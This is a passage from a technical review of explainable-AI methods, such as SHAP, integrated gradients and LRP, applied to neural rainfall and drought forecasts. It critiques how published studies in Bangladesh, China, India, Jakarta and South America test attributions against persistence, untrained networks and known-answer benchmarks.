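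Beating one reference is not enough, as Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026) found for Bangladesh in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*. They forecast a drought index, SPEI, for the country's eight divisions one to three months ahead, training on data up to 2018 and testing on 2019–2024. SPEI adds up rainfall minus potential evaporation over 3, 6 or 12 months and expresses the total as a departure from normal for the time of year.

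For the three-month index at a lead of three months, a boosted-tree model had a skill of 0.439 against persistence, the highest in the study, but it forecast none of the 119 drought months. Two three-month totals that end three months apart share no months, so their correlation ρ was close to zero and the error of persistence was almost twice the variance. The tree model beat persistence only because persistence was so poor. A constant forecast equal to the test-period average would have had a higher skill, 0.497.

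The 12-month index had the opposite problem. A convolutional network explained 87% of its variance one month ahead, but persistence explained 85%. The network's skill was 0.148, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.30. An attribution study of this network would mostly explain how it adjusts the persistence forecast, which requires no trained model.

The model also needs skill on the cases that the study interprets. One month ahead, the best network for the three-month index had a skill of 0.408 against persistence, but it predicted on average only 42 of the 119 drought months, while persistence predicted 66. Averaging its SHAP values over the observed drought months would therefore mostly explain forecasts of no drought. The same can happen with heavy rain, because training on squared error pulls uncertain forecasts towards the average. SHAP values explain only the forecast, not the part of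 a downpour that the network failed to predict.

Measured skill also depends on the verification data. Ahnaf and Sarkar trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, then scored the same forecasts against an index computed from rain gauges for 2019–2022. Skill fell from 0.419 to 0.298 for the three-month index and from 0.374 to 0.121 for the six-month one. The SHAP values stayed the same because the networks and their inputs had not changed. A study that reports skill only against the reanalysis may therefore overstate how much can be learned about real rain from its attributions.

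### Stability across training runs

A random seed sets the network's starting weights, the order of the training samples and other random choices. Ahnaf and Sarkar trained every model with five seeds and computed SHAP values for all five versions of the best network for each index. They used a gradient-based explainer with 150 background sequences, summed the values over time for each predictor, and averaged the absolute values of the sums.

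| Index | Precipitation | Past values of the index | Solar radiation | What held in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.176 ± 0.013 | 0.173 ± 0.017 | 0.084 ± 0.012 | The same top three |
| 6 months | 0.114 ± 0.008 | 0.070 ± 0.009 | 0.069 ± 0.003 | The same top three, with precipitation first |
| 12 months | 0.066 ± 0.013 | 0.128 ± 0.043 | Not in a stable position | Only first place, for past values of the index |

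The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations over the seeds. For the three-month index, precipitation and past index values are tied. If the two vary independently between runs, the *Z* test from the previous section gives about 0.3, far below the 1.96 needed to call one larger. A single run would still have put one first, and someone could have tried to explain that order. For the 12-month index, precipitation came second in four of the five runs. Ahnaf and Sarkar do not interpret the lower ranks, because those changed between runs.

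In these results, the ranking was least stable where the networks improved least on persistence. When persistence is already a strong reference, several small corrections to it can do about equally well, so which one a network learns depends on the seed. At longer leads, even the sign of the skill depended on the seed. Three months ahead, skill ranged from −0.702 to 0.170 across the five versions of the 12-month network.

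Researchers can reasonably leave failed runs out when averaging attributions, but they should identify those runs using validation years. Dropping runs because of their test scores would make the remaining networks look more skilful than they are.

The sign of an attribution can also depend on whether a model predicts a value or its change. In the Bangladesh results, high past values of the index lowered the networks' output, although a wet spell makes next month's index more likely to be high. This happened because the networks predicted the change since the latest value. Suppose the best forecast of next month's index is 0.64 times this month's. The best forecast of the change is then −0.36 times this month's value. Both versions give the same forecast for next month, but the SHAP slope for this month's value is positive in the first and negative in the second. Recent rain should likewise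 have a negative slope in a network that predicts how much the rain will change.

Because the five rankings are similar, the order is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. The similarity does not show that the SHAP values describe the networks correctly, because an attribution method can produce the same error every time.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks whether the model relies most on the inputs with the largest attributions. As in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, the researcher resets the inputs to their baseline values one by one, in order of attribution, and reruns the model each time. If the ranking is good, the forecast moves towards the baseline output much faster than when the researcher resets the inputs in random order. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the real values back.

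After replacing inputs, a researcher can measure either the change in the forecast or the loss of accuracy. If the model has no skill, only the change in the forecast is informative. In the Indonesian study, a constant forecast of rain was as accurate as the network, so replacing all the inputs could hardly have reduced the accuracy.

Deletion also tests the order of attributions better than their size. In the toy model *rain = 2 + 4h + 3w + 5hw*, removing humidity from the 14 mm storm lowers the forecast by 9 mm, and removing ascent lowers it by 8 mm. The SHAP values are in the same order but smaller, at 6.5 and 5.5 mm, because each removal takes away the whole 5 mm joint effect, which SHAP splits between the two inputs. A mismatch in size therefore doesn't indicate an error when inputs interact.

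Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, point out that a deletion test can only compare methods with each other. The method whose ranking produces the steepest drop is the best of those tested, but an untested ranking might produce a much steeper one. The replacements can also create the unrealistic input combinations that affect marginal SHAP, so a sudden change in the forecast may result more from the unrealistic input than from the missing information.

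A model can also pass the test because of an effect that has no physical meaning. In the model 20*a* − 10*b* from the previous section, setting the earlier humidity *b* to zero raises the forecast from 10 to 20 mm, as *b*'s marginal SHAP value of −10 mm implies, although nothing in the data supports that effect.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Part of an attribution pattern can exist before training. An untrained LSTM already has forget gates, so its attributions may fade at longer lags. On a day after a downpour, the previous day's rain may be five standard deviations above its mean, and even random weights can then give it a large attribution. To separate these effects from learning, a researcher can compute attributions for a copy of the network with random weights, using the same preprocessing, baseline and explained cases.

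*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* combines this control with a physical reference and keeps three questions apart:

- Is the attribution faithful to the model?
- Does it agree with a simulator that receives the same query?
- Does it come from training, or from the architecture alone?

The study compared four types of network that forecast water levels, from purely data-driven to almost entirely physics-based. It divided the credit for each forecast peak among future rain, storm surge and tide. These three inputs have only eight combinations, so the researchers could compute exact SHAP values. For the canals of Miami-Dade County in Florida, the values passed the sum check to within 0.00003 cm, but that check does not test whether the network responds to surge as a real canal would.

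The researchers used a coastal drainage system simulated in SWMM, a physical stormwater model, as a reference. They trained the networks on 600 simulated storms. For 150 test storms, they ran the same eight combinations through the simulator and each network, with no future rain and no future surge as the baseline for both.

The networks had learned which places rain affects most. Their ranking of 207 locations by rain attribution correlated with the simulator's ranking at 0.94 for the two most data-driven networks, and at 0.83 and 0.77 for the two physics-based ones. Untrained copies reached only 0.15 to 0.39. All four trained networks understated the effect by 3 to 14.5 cm on average, compared with 48.5 cm for a model that ignores rain.

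For storm surge, the rank correlations were 0.02 to 0.03 for the data-driven networks and 0.24 to 0.29 for the physics-based ones. Untrained copies of the physics-based networks already reached 0.13 and 0.17. The average error was 2.28 to 2.33 cm, compared with 2.36 cm if surge were ignored. The networks had learned almost nothing about surge, although their SHAP values for it were faithful.

No such reference exists for Miami-Dade, where the untrained copies mentioned in the first section gave surge attributions close to the trained ones. Near the coast, the largest tenth of these attributions exceeded 6.7 to 12.5 cm in the three trained networks with physics built in, and 5.0 to 6.3 cm in their untrained copies. The architecture alone links the tide gauges to the nearby canals and fixes the direction in which water flows. The rain attributions came from training. At stations that respond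 to rain, the corresponding threshold was 0.5 to 1.7 cm in the trained networks and at most 0.15 cm in the untrained copies. Comparison with an untrained copy can thus support the attributions for one predictor and cast doubt on those for another in the same network, so researchers need to make the comparison for each predictor. A rain network with a built-in moisture budget might likewise give moisture convergence a positive attribution before any training on rain data.

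The study used only one untrained copy of each architecture, and random networks can differ a lot from one another. Running ten or twenty takes little compute, since none of them needs training, and shows how much the architecture's attributions vary by chance.

Two data-driven networks had similar accuracy but responded differently to added rain, which forecast scores alone would not have shown. Given the observed rain, they explained 93% and 94% of the variance in water level. When the researchers added an inch of rain, one network predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where the simulated peak rose. The other made this mistake a tenth as often.

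Agreement rates, like forecasts, should be compared with a baseline. Researchers tested whether integrated gradients could identify whether rain or surge would more easily push a network's own forecast over a flood threshold. For one network, it was right in 88 to 95% of cases at stations that respond to rain, but always answering "rain" was right in 90 to 97%. Integrated gradients never identified surge in the cases where surge was the easier route. Similarly, a claim that humidity ranked first in 90% of a network's wet forecasts would mean little if humidity also ranked first in 90% of its dry ones.

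### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to check an attribution method is to test it on a problem whose correct attributions are known. The sea surface temperature maps of Krell and colleagues are one example, and Mamalakis and colleagues posted a similar benchmark earlier, in 2021. The 2021 benchmark has a million artificial maps with 458 grid points each, and the quantity to predict is again a sum of separate curves, one for each point. Each curve passes through zero at the average temperature, so a point's true contribution, measured from a baseline of zero, is the value of its curve.

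They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. It explained just over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then correlated the attribution map for each test case with the true one. Integrated gradients, input-times-gradient, one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a method that sets one input at a time to zero each had an average correlation of about 0.8. The plain gradient, which measures sensitivity, averaged almost zero.

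Even with near-perfect forecasts, the best methods scored below 1, partly because a network can divide the contributions differently among correlated points. Input-times-gradient reached only about 0.55 for the linear regression, so a less accurate model gave attributions further from the truth. This is another reason to check skill first, because few rain networks explain close to 99% of the variance.

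The benchmark did not include SHAP, but SHAP would probably also have scored about 0.8. In a sum of separate curves, an input adds the same amount whichever other inputs are present, so its SHAP value is exactly the value of its curve, which is also what setting that input to zero gives. Because the benchmark uses such a sum, it cannot show how well SHAP works when ingredients multiply.

A second benchmark, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), tested DeepSHAP on a convolutional network. It used 500,000 synthetic images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more area and was right for over 99% of the test images. Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a circular frame should count towards "circles" and every pixel in a square frame should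 count against it.

| Method | Correlation with the truth in the example images |
|---|---|
| LRP with a combination of rules | 0.8–0.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, input-times-gradient | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

DeepSHAP got most of the signs right but produced noisy maps. A likely cause is gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary so erratically between neighbouring inputs that they resemble random noise. For a precipitation network that takes maps as input, this suggests that DeepSHAP is more trustworthy for a whole region than for a single grid cell. Neither benchmark covered LSTMs or transformers, so the scores do not apply to sequence models, where the handling of gates adds another source of error.

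DeepSHAP did better in a test of whether attributions change with the units of the input. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed exactly the same, like converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius. DeepSHAP's maps hardly changed, because its background samples shifted along with the data. Integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and most of the LRP rules now gave zero attribution to the frames, whose pixels had become zero. Integrated gradients would have given its original answer if the baseline had also been shifted, from 0 to −1. This mistake is easy to make with rainfall data, where a dry day is recorded as zero. With a zero baseline in raw units, integrated gradients can never attribute any of a prediction to yesterday having been dry.

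Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, question how far such benchmarks can settle the matter. A trained network only approximates the formula behind the data, so the formula's contributions need not be the network's. Methods that define a contribution differently would also have different correct answers. They instead scored the attribution methods on five properties, each relative to a random attribution map:

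- robustness: a small change in the input changes the attributions only slightly;
- faithfulness: changing inputs with large attributions changes the prediction;
- randomisation: replacing the network's weights with random ones changes the attributions;
- complexity: the attributions concentrate on a few inputs;
- localisation: the attributions fall in the region where one expects them.

Their test problem used 40 simulations from one climate model, covering 1920 to 2080. A fully connected network and a convolutional network each predicted the decade from a map of annual mean temperature. The attribution methods included DeepSHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and several based on plain gradients.

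No group of methods scored best on every criterion. Integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and LRP scored well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but poorly on randomisation. The gradient-based methods were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but worse on faithfulness and complexity. Scores for robustness, complexity and localisation also depended on the type of network, so Bommer and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on the problem at hand.

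The poor randomisation scores are also relevant to SHAP because, in a linear model, SHAP works like the methods that received them. It multiplies a property of the network by the input's distance from the baseline, and randomising the weights changes only the first factor. A SHAP map for a heavy-rain forecast may therefore trace a plume of moist air partly because the input differs most from the baseline there. A map from an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the resemblance to the plume remains without learning.

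Choosing an attribution method by its localisation score is risky in a rain study. The score is higher when attributions fall where a meteorologist expects them, so reporting that the chosen method agrees with meteorology would be circular.

To test a particular rain model's SHAP values against known answers, a researcher can keep the real input sequences, with their correlations and seasons, and replace the observed rain with the output of a formula. The formula might multiply yesterday's humidity by yesterday's ascent. Because it uses only two inputs, computing its exact SHAP values takes four input combinations per background sample. The researcher then trains the same LSTM architecture on the artificial rain and compares its DeepSHAP values with the exact ones.

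If DeepSHAP's values disagree with the formula, running the slower Permutation Explainer on the same network, with the same background samples, helps locate the error. If the Permutation Explainer's values match the formula, DeepSHAP's values are wrong for that network. If they match DeepSHAP's, the network has learned a different relation from the one in the formula, perhaps by using humidity from two days ago in place of yesterday's. Repeating the test with fewer training days shows how much data the LSTM needs for its attributions to match the formula, and whether the real record is long enough.

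## What published precipitation studies found

Most published studies that explain a rain model conclude that it agrees with physics, but they agree much less with one another about which inputs matter. Moisture ranks first in one study and nearly last in another, and wind matters most in Bengaluru but hardly at all in Mumbai. The only recurring result is that recent rain, or another measurement of the same rain, usually ranks at or near the top when a model receives it as an input.

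### Rain as a predictor of rain

Domingos, de Santiago Júnior and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Explainable AI Methods for Seasonal Precipitation*, predicted each season's rainfall over South America from the season before. Their data covered 1980 to early 2020 on a 2.5-degree grid, with 2019 held back for testing. The predictors were past rainfall, pressure, temperature at the surface and at 850 hPa, specific humidity at 850 hPa and three wind components. They applied SHAP to an LSTM for autumn and spring.

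In autumn, past rain and 850 hPa temperature had the most impact, and latitude and longitude also ranked highly. In spring, past rain had the most impact, followed by latitude, then west-east wind and temperature at 850 hPa. Domingos and colleagues do not mention specific humidity among the top predictors in either season, though it is the most obvious predictor of rain among the inputs. They conclude that the network makes "interpretable and consistent decisions".

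The LSTM's R², the share of variance it explained, was between 0.85 and 0.93 depending on the season, while the Brazilian physical climate model BAM reached 0.43 at best. These scores probably come from only four maps, one per season. Domingos and colleagues report the share of the wettest 5% of grid points that each model detected in each season. Every share is a multiple of 1/34, as expected from a single map, because 5% of their 672 grid points is about 34. R² over one map mostly measures whether the model puts heavy rain over the Amazon and little over the Atacama desert. The long-term average map would get that right too, but Domingos and colleagues did not score it. A network that had learned little beyond this average would rely on location and past rain, and both rank highly in the SHAP results here.

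Domingos and colleagues are also inconsistent about which predictors they used. They write that they removed surface pressure and 850 hPa temperature because both correlated strongly with other predictors. Yet 850 hPa temperature is one of the two leading predictors in autumn, and pressure raises the predicted rain in their breakdown of a spring forecast. Perhaps the LSTM still used both variables. In that case, 850 hPa temperature shares credit with surface temperature, and the split depends on chance differences in training. Or the SHAP plots may come from an earlier version of the network, in which case they do not explain the model whose skill the paper reports.

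The order of the time labels is also doubtful. The LSTM reads three steps, t0, t1 and t2, and Domingos and colleagues treat t0 as the present and t2 as two steps back. LSTM input arrays usually run forward in time, which would make t2 the latest step. The leading predictor would then be the most recent rain, which is ordinary persistence, and the influential temperature would be the oldest of the three.

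Rainfall inputs dominate even more in the network by Ye and colleagues, which corrects existing rain estimates instead of forecasting. It combines six rainfall products with four ERA5 variables to estimate daily rain over China. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with gauge-based data, compared with 0.56 for the best single product. Two satellite products, GPM and GSMaP, each received more than 20% of the total SHAP importance. Among the ERA5 variables, surface pressure received the most, at 11%, and soil moisture the least, at 0.2%.

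Of the six products, ERA5 rainfall had the highest correlation with the gauge data but received less than 6% of the importance. An input's rank in the network is therefore a poor guide to how well it measures rain. The result is also evidence against Ye and colleagues' view that this ranking shows the ability of deep learning to give weakly correlated inputs less weight. ERA5 rainfall may have ranked low because it overlaps with the ERA5 pressure, temperature and dew point that the network also reads, while the satellites supply information that those variables lack.

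A high SHAP value that reflects persistence can also be mistaken for evidence of local meteorology. *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes* (2025) describes models that forecast fog, rain and smog at airports. For low visibility at Santiago, Chile, current visibility had the highest SHAP importance, 0.42. The paper links this to temperature inversions that trap air in the valley. Inversions may make visibility there unusually persistent, but current visibility would probably also be the most important feature in a short-range forecast on an open plain. Comparing its importance at Santiago and at airports outside valleys, at the same lead time, would test the explanation.

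### Moisture against lift

Rain needs both moisture and ascent, so studies that rank one above the other seem to be saying something about physics. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical-Environment-Driven Multi-Stream Deep Neural Network*, give the most precise ranking. They combined records from 976 weather stations in the Chinese province of Anhui with ERA5 data for 2021 to 2024, and sorted 71 variables into five groups. Each group enters the network through its own branch, and the branches merge later. With integrated gradients they obtained these shares:

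| Group | Share of the attributions |
|---|---|
| Dynamic conditions | 45% |
| Thermal instability | 25% |
| Vertical structure | 15% |
| Water vapour | 10% |
| Composite indices | 5% |

These numbers depend on how many variables each group contains. If all 71 variables had equal attributions, a group of 32 would receive 45% and a group of seven would receive 10%. Averaging within groups could reverse the ranking. For instance, with 40 dynamic variables and five moisture variables, the average moisture variable would receive 2% and the average dynamic variable 1.1%.

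The shares also depend on how the variables are grouped. Moisture flux convergence depends on both wind and humidity, so it could reasonably go into either group. Composite indices often combine temperature and humidity at several levels, so the other groups already contain much of their information, and a low share for the indices is weak evidence about their value to a forecaster. The design of the network's branches may also favour some groups before training starts. Repeating the calculation with a second sensible grouping, and with an untrained copy of the network, would show how much of the 45% reflects the weather rather than the grouping or the network's design.

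The choice of cases may also have lowered the share for moisture. Liu and colleagues report a threat score of 0.851 (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) and a Matthews correlation of 0.844, which also accounts for correct forecasts of no heavy rain. If heavy rain were rare in the test set, a threat score of 0.851 would correspond to a Matthews correlation of about 0.92. The lower reported value implies that roughly half of the test cases had heavy rain.

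That is far from everyday conditions. If the errors divide evenly between misses and false alarms, the same network applied to data with heavy rain in only 1% of cases would still detect 92% of the heavy-rain cases, but false alarms would lower its threat score to about 0.11. The shares would change as well. If the dry half of the sample consists mainly of humid summer days, moisture hardly distinguishes the two halves, so the attribution goes to ascent. If it consists of ordinary days from the whole year, moisture should have a larger share.

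Liu and colleagues also found that the attribution of relative humidity at 700 hPa changes sign at 80%, which they call a critical threshold. But in a nearly linear model, an attribution changes sign where the input equals its baseline. The 80% may therefore just be the sample's average relative humidity, used as the baseline. An average near 80% would be unsurprising in a sample where half the cases bring heavy rain. One could test this by moving the baseline to 60% and checking whether the sign change moves with it. A physical threshold would appear as a bend in the attribution curve at 80% whatever the baseline.

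Hardiano and Setiawan (2025), in *Leveraging Sequential and Attention-based Deep Learning Architectures for Accurate Daily Rainfall Prediction*, used SHAP to choose ten predictors of daily rainfall in Jakarta from ERA5 and satellite data for 2001 to 2021. Vertically integrated moisture flux divergence ranked highest, followed by the dew point near the ground, outgoing long-wave radiation (low where cloud tops are high and cold) and the rain water held in the air column. Temperature and the west-east wind near the surface contributed very little. Hardiano and Setiawan made this ranking before training their LSTM and transformer, so it cannot explain those models, and they do not say which model it does explain.

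The divergence variable measures how much water vapour the winds carry out of a column of air, so negative values mean that moisture is building up. Its correlation with daily rain was −0.83, which has the expected sign. This agreement was hard to avoid because, over a few days, the rain that falls from a column must roughly equal the vapour that flows in plus local evaporation. ERA5's rain comes from a forecast model that also tracks this water budget, so the ranking largely recovers that model's water budget. Rain water in the column is even closer to the target, since it is rain that has not yet landed.

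Hardiano and Setiawan explain the result by *vertical* moisture flux, which carries latent heat upward, but their variable describes horizontal flow summed over height. The two are related, because air that converges near the ground has to rise. Their claim of physical relevance still holds despite the mix-up, because both quantities have a textbook link to rain.

One study trained its networks on moisture flux divergence alone to isolate its contribution, because it overlaps with the other predictors. Few studies run this useful test. With ten days of input, the LSTM reached an R² of 0.88 from that variable alone, against 0.85 from all ten predictors. The other nine did not improve R² at that input length, whatever their SHAP values.

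However, the high scores depend on smoothing. The LSTM's R² was 0.94 with five-day moving averages and 0.45 with the raw daily data. Five-day averages for neighbouring days share four days of data, so they would have a correlation of 0.8 even if daily rain were completely random. If the averages are centred, the predictors for the last input day also contain values from the two days after it.

Moisture also ranks first in the global model from *Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction*. The attributions are for cloud and rain in the most intense part of one storm, Hurricane Ian, in late September 2022. Earlier amounts of snow and rain water ranked highly, along with the humidity and wind inputs listed in the first section. The method was input-times-gradient, measured from the time average, and inputs were ranked by absolute value.

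The paper's summary says that the attributions confirm the model's dependence on "relative humidity and wind convergence". The evidence for relative humidity is direct, but the claim about convergence rests on the high rank of the 700 hPa wind, which the paper links to low-level jets and converging fronts. The network's 21 diagnostic inputs include divergence at seven pressure levels, yet relative humidity is the only diagnostic the paper names among the highest-ranked inputs. Dependence on convergence would most naturally show up in the divergence inputs. The network may instead compute convergence from neighbouring wind values, so the claim could still be right, but a ranking of single inputs cannot settle it.

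### Four cities and several explanations

Ghosh, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Short-Term Precipitation Prediction in Four Major Indian Cities*, trained a separate network for each city on ERA5 data for the monsoon months of 1998 to 2020. Each network is a ConvLSTM, an LSTM that reads sequences of maps, and uses seven days of input to predict the next day's rain averaged over the city. They interpreted the networks with four methods other than SHAP. They shuffled each predictor and measured how much the error rose (permutation importance), and reduced each predictor slightly and measured how much the forecast changed. They also masked one input day at a time, and mapped the most influential areas with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for convolutional networks.

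| City | Largest rise in error after shuffling | Largest change in forecast after a small reduction | Physical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | Wind speed and wind components | Wind components | Brief, local storms |
| Mumbai | Convective rain rate, cloud cover | Convective rain rate | Weather systems from the sea |
| Delhi | No clear leader | Convective rain rate, lagged two days | A combination of many regional factors |
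| Kolkata | Evaporation, surface temperature | Several in a near tie, including pressure and evaporation | Long moist spells |

Each of the four readings is plausible, but together they could explain almost any outcome. A leading wind variable is read as a sign of local storms, a leading rain variable as a sign of the ocean's influence, and the lack of a leader as a sign of mixed causes. The result for Mumbai comes closest to conflicting with known meteorology. The summer monsoon blows onshore there, so wind would be expected to matter, yet it ranked low in both tests. A possible reason is that the monsoon wind blows onshore on most days of the season, so it does little to help the network distinguish wet days from dry ones. Ghosh and colleagues mention the low rank but do not discuss it as a problem.

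The differences between cities are based on very small changes in error. Shuffling the leading predictor raised the error by less than 3% in Bengaluru, about 1.5% in Mumbai and 0.3% in Kolkata. In Delhi, shuffling most predictors left the error unchanged or slightly lowered it. The inputs overlap, since the networks receive both the convective and the large-scale rain rate, along with copies of every variable from one, two and three days earlier. When one version of the information is shuffled, the network still has the others. Masking the entire last day in Mumbai raised the error by about 8%, far more than shuffling any one variable.

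The lagged copies also undermine the results on memory. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Bengaluru and Mumbai networks rely mainly on the most recent day. But an earlier day's values are repeated in the steps for up to three following days, so masking that day removes only one of up to four copies. The last day's values appear only once, so that day would look the most important even if the network used every day equally.

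The reported root-mean-square error of 0.52 mm a day is also hard to believe for a forecast one day ahead. Mumbai receives more than 2,400 mm of rain a year, mostly in the four monsoon months, when it averages nearly 20 mm a day. The error is under 3% of that average. The networks predict the logarithm of 1 plus the rainfall, and the error may be in those units. If so, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.7.

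Ghosh and colleagues interpret their results more cautiously than most. They note that correlated inputs distort permutation importance and that small perturbations can push a model into rare conditions. They claim only that the model's behaviour is compatible with known rainfall patterns.

Wind also ranked first at San Francisco's airport in *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning*, where the south-north component had a SHAP importance of 0.35 for rain. The paper connects this with the "Pineapple Express", a stream of moist air that reaches California from the direction of Hawaii. If the model learned this mechanism, a southerly wind at the station should raise its rain forecast and a northerly one should lower it. The importance score cannot confirm this, because a model that had learned the opposite rule could have the same score.

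### When the designers put the physics in

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Deep Learning Method With Squeeze and Excitation Block*, forecast rain that falls far from a tropical cyclone but draws on moisture from it. Their network for East Asia takes in ERA5 fields, moisture transport, recent satellite rain data and a terrain map. The explanation comes from the weights that a small component, the squeeze-and-excitation block, learns for each kind of input. When they built atmospheric knowledge into the activation functions and the training objective, the weight on terrain rose by 19% on average over 2021 to 2023. In the extreme rainfall in Henan in July 2021, it rose by 22%, and the threat score for heavy rain rose by 0.44.

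More weight on terrain makes sense for Henan, where mountains help lift the incoming air. But the shift came from changes the researchers made with atmospheric physics in mind, so it is weaker evidence than the same shift would be in a network that learned from data alone. The gain in forecast skill is more convincing, although the test years contained only 51 of the moisture clusters the researchers track.

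SHAP could not have produced this finding. The terrain map is the same in every forecast, so replacing it with the terrain from any background day changes nothing, and its marginal SHAP value is always zero. A high attention weight and a SHAP value of zero would both be correct here, because an attention weight is a scaling factor inside the network, while a SHAP value measures a difference from the baseline. Studies that use different methods can therefore report different importance for the same predictor even when their findings about the weather are consistent.

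### The studies side by side

| Study | Region and data | Model and reported skill | Attribution method | Leading predictors | Claim about physics | Expectation stated first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos and colleagues | South America, 1980–2020, tested on 2019 | LSTM; R² 0.85–0.93 | SHAP | Past rain, 850 hPa temperature, latitude, west-east wind | Consistent link between atmospheric states and rain | No |
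| Liu and colleagues | Anhui, 2021–2024, stations and ERA5 | Five-branch network; threat score 0.851 | Integrated gradients | Dynamic group 45%, thermal 25% | Insight into what triggers heavy rain | The groups, not their order |
| Hardiano and Setiawan | Jakarta, ERA5 and satellite, 2001–2021 | LSTM; R² 0.94 smoothed, 0.45 raw | SHAP | Moisture flux divergence, dew point | Leading predictor is physically relevant | No |
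| Ghosh and colleagues | Four Indian cities, ERA5, 1998–2020 | ConvLSTM; error 0.21–1.80 mm a day | Shuffling, perturbation, masking, Grad-CAM | Different in each city | Compatible with known rainfall patterns | No |
| Ye and colleagues | China, 2001–2020, six rain products and ERA5 | Two linked TransUNets; correlation 0.75 | SHAP | Two satellite products, surface pressure | Physically interpretable | Only for the rain/no-rain input |
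| *Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction* | Global ERA5, 2018–2022; one hurricane explained | Recurrent network; beats the US GFS forecast on several cloud and rain measures | Input-times-gradient | Relative humidity, 700 hPa wind, low-level humidity | Physically consistent pathways | In general terms |
| Xiao and colleagues | East Asia, July–September, 2001–2023 | Convolutional network; heavy-rain score up 0.18 | Attention weights | Terrain gains weight | Better physical interpretability | Yes, and built in |

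Most of the disagreements in the table come from differences in study design rather than physics. The South American model uses monthly data on a 2.5-degree grid, while the Anhui model identifies short bursts of heavy rain, so there is no reason for their rankings to match. Three of the seven studies use SHAP, but with different inputs. Humidity cannot rank high when the network also receives rainfall itself as an input, and convergence is missing from the ranking if a study leaves it out. A fair comparison would need two models with the same inputs and target, explained against the same baseline.

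Moisture and ascent appear somewhere in most of the lists, as expected from physics. Air temperature and wind vary most from study to study, and their physically expected signs are also the least definite.

### How often a ranking could have counted against the model

Five of the seven studies base their case for physical agreement mainly on the size of the attributions or weights. Size alone doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers predicted rainfall, so it can't contradict an expected sign. Because the inputs all have some connection to rain, almost any ranking of them would have looked plausible.

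The Anhui study and the Chinese merging study also report how the attribution changes with the predictor's value, so their results could have contradicted known physical mechanisms. In Anhui, the network responded strongly to upward motion at 500 hPa, and moist air at 700 hPa raised the output while drier air lowered it. Both responses are consistent with physics. The direction of the humidity effect is more reliable than the 80% figure, because a change of baseline would not usually reverse it.

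For China, Ye and colleagues found that low surface pressure, a high dew point and a high temperature all raised the estimated rain. They attribute these effects, respectively, to rising air in low-pressure systems, the moisture that deep clouds need, and the larger amount of vapour that warm air can hold. The temperature effect is harder to explain this way because the network also receives the dew point, which fixes the amount of vapour near the ground. With the vapour fixed, a higher temperature should lower the estimate.

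The seasonal cycle could produce all three signs. Much of China gets its rain in summer, when the air is warm and humid and the pressure is low. Ye and colleagues standardised each variable over time but did not describe removing the seasonal cycle, so a high temperature value may only indicate that it is summer. Computing SHAP values against background days from the same month would show whether the signs remain. If the temperature sign then became negative, the agreement with physics would improve, but the published explanation for the positive sign would no longer apply.

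In the same study, soil moisture is at the bottom of the ranking, and Ye and colleagues write that its share is tiny because rain wets the soil more than wet soil causes rain. That would be a good reason if their network forecast rain, but it estimates rain that has already fallen, and wet topsoil is evidence of such rain. The same direction of cause and effect would therefore also have explained soil moisture ranking first.

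A network without skill can still have physically plausible leading predictors. The Indonesian LSTM from the previous section forecast rain nearly every day, yet its leading predictors were rainfall, humidity and temperature, which would not stand out among those in the table.

In *the rain check*, Google researchers set out expectations that a rain model should meet and tested them on a model they knew to be flawed. They varied one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others fixed, and checked whether the forecast moved in the right direction. More lightning, for example, should mean more rain. They then checked whether an attribution method ranked the inputs sensibly, with the current radar echo above surface temperature. They attributed both the model's forecast and its error to the inputs. They report "several interesting issues" with the model, so the expectations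 were specific enough for it to fail some of them.

A model could fail such a test on weather that never happens, such as the highest lightning count in an otherwise clear sky. Restricting each sweep to values that occur alongside the fixed inputs would avoid most of these failures and keep the test just as strict.

The Hurricane Laura case by Lucatelli and colleagues, described earlier, is the other example of an attribution that counted against a model. Upper-level temperature ranked high and moisture hardly featured, but the forecast had already failed. Temperature also ranked near the top for the South American LSTM, and humidity was not among the leading predictors named. However, that model scored well, and Domingos and colleagues interpreted the ranking as physically consistent.

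## A test on cyclones and heavy rain in Western Norway

Most heavy rain in Western Norway comes from North Atlantic lows, which drive moist air up the mountains behind the coast. A network that relies on this mechanism to forecast rain should therefore give large attributions to the winds and pressure around lows, whose positions are known from weather records. Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski tested this in *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*, a preprint from June 2026. Their network could have failed the test by giving large attributions to Asia or the tropics, which would have been hard to explain physically.

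The Western Norway test used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a forecast back through the network layer by layer, rather than SHAP, so its percentages do not apply to SHAP. The same procedure can be used with SHAP, because it needs only a map of attributions and a catalogue of weather systems, but most of its weaknesses would remain.

### The network and its skill

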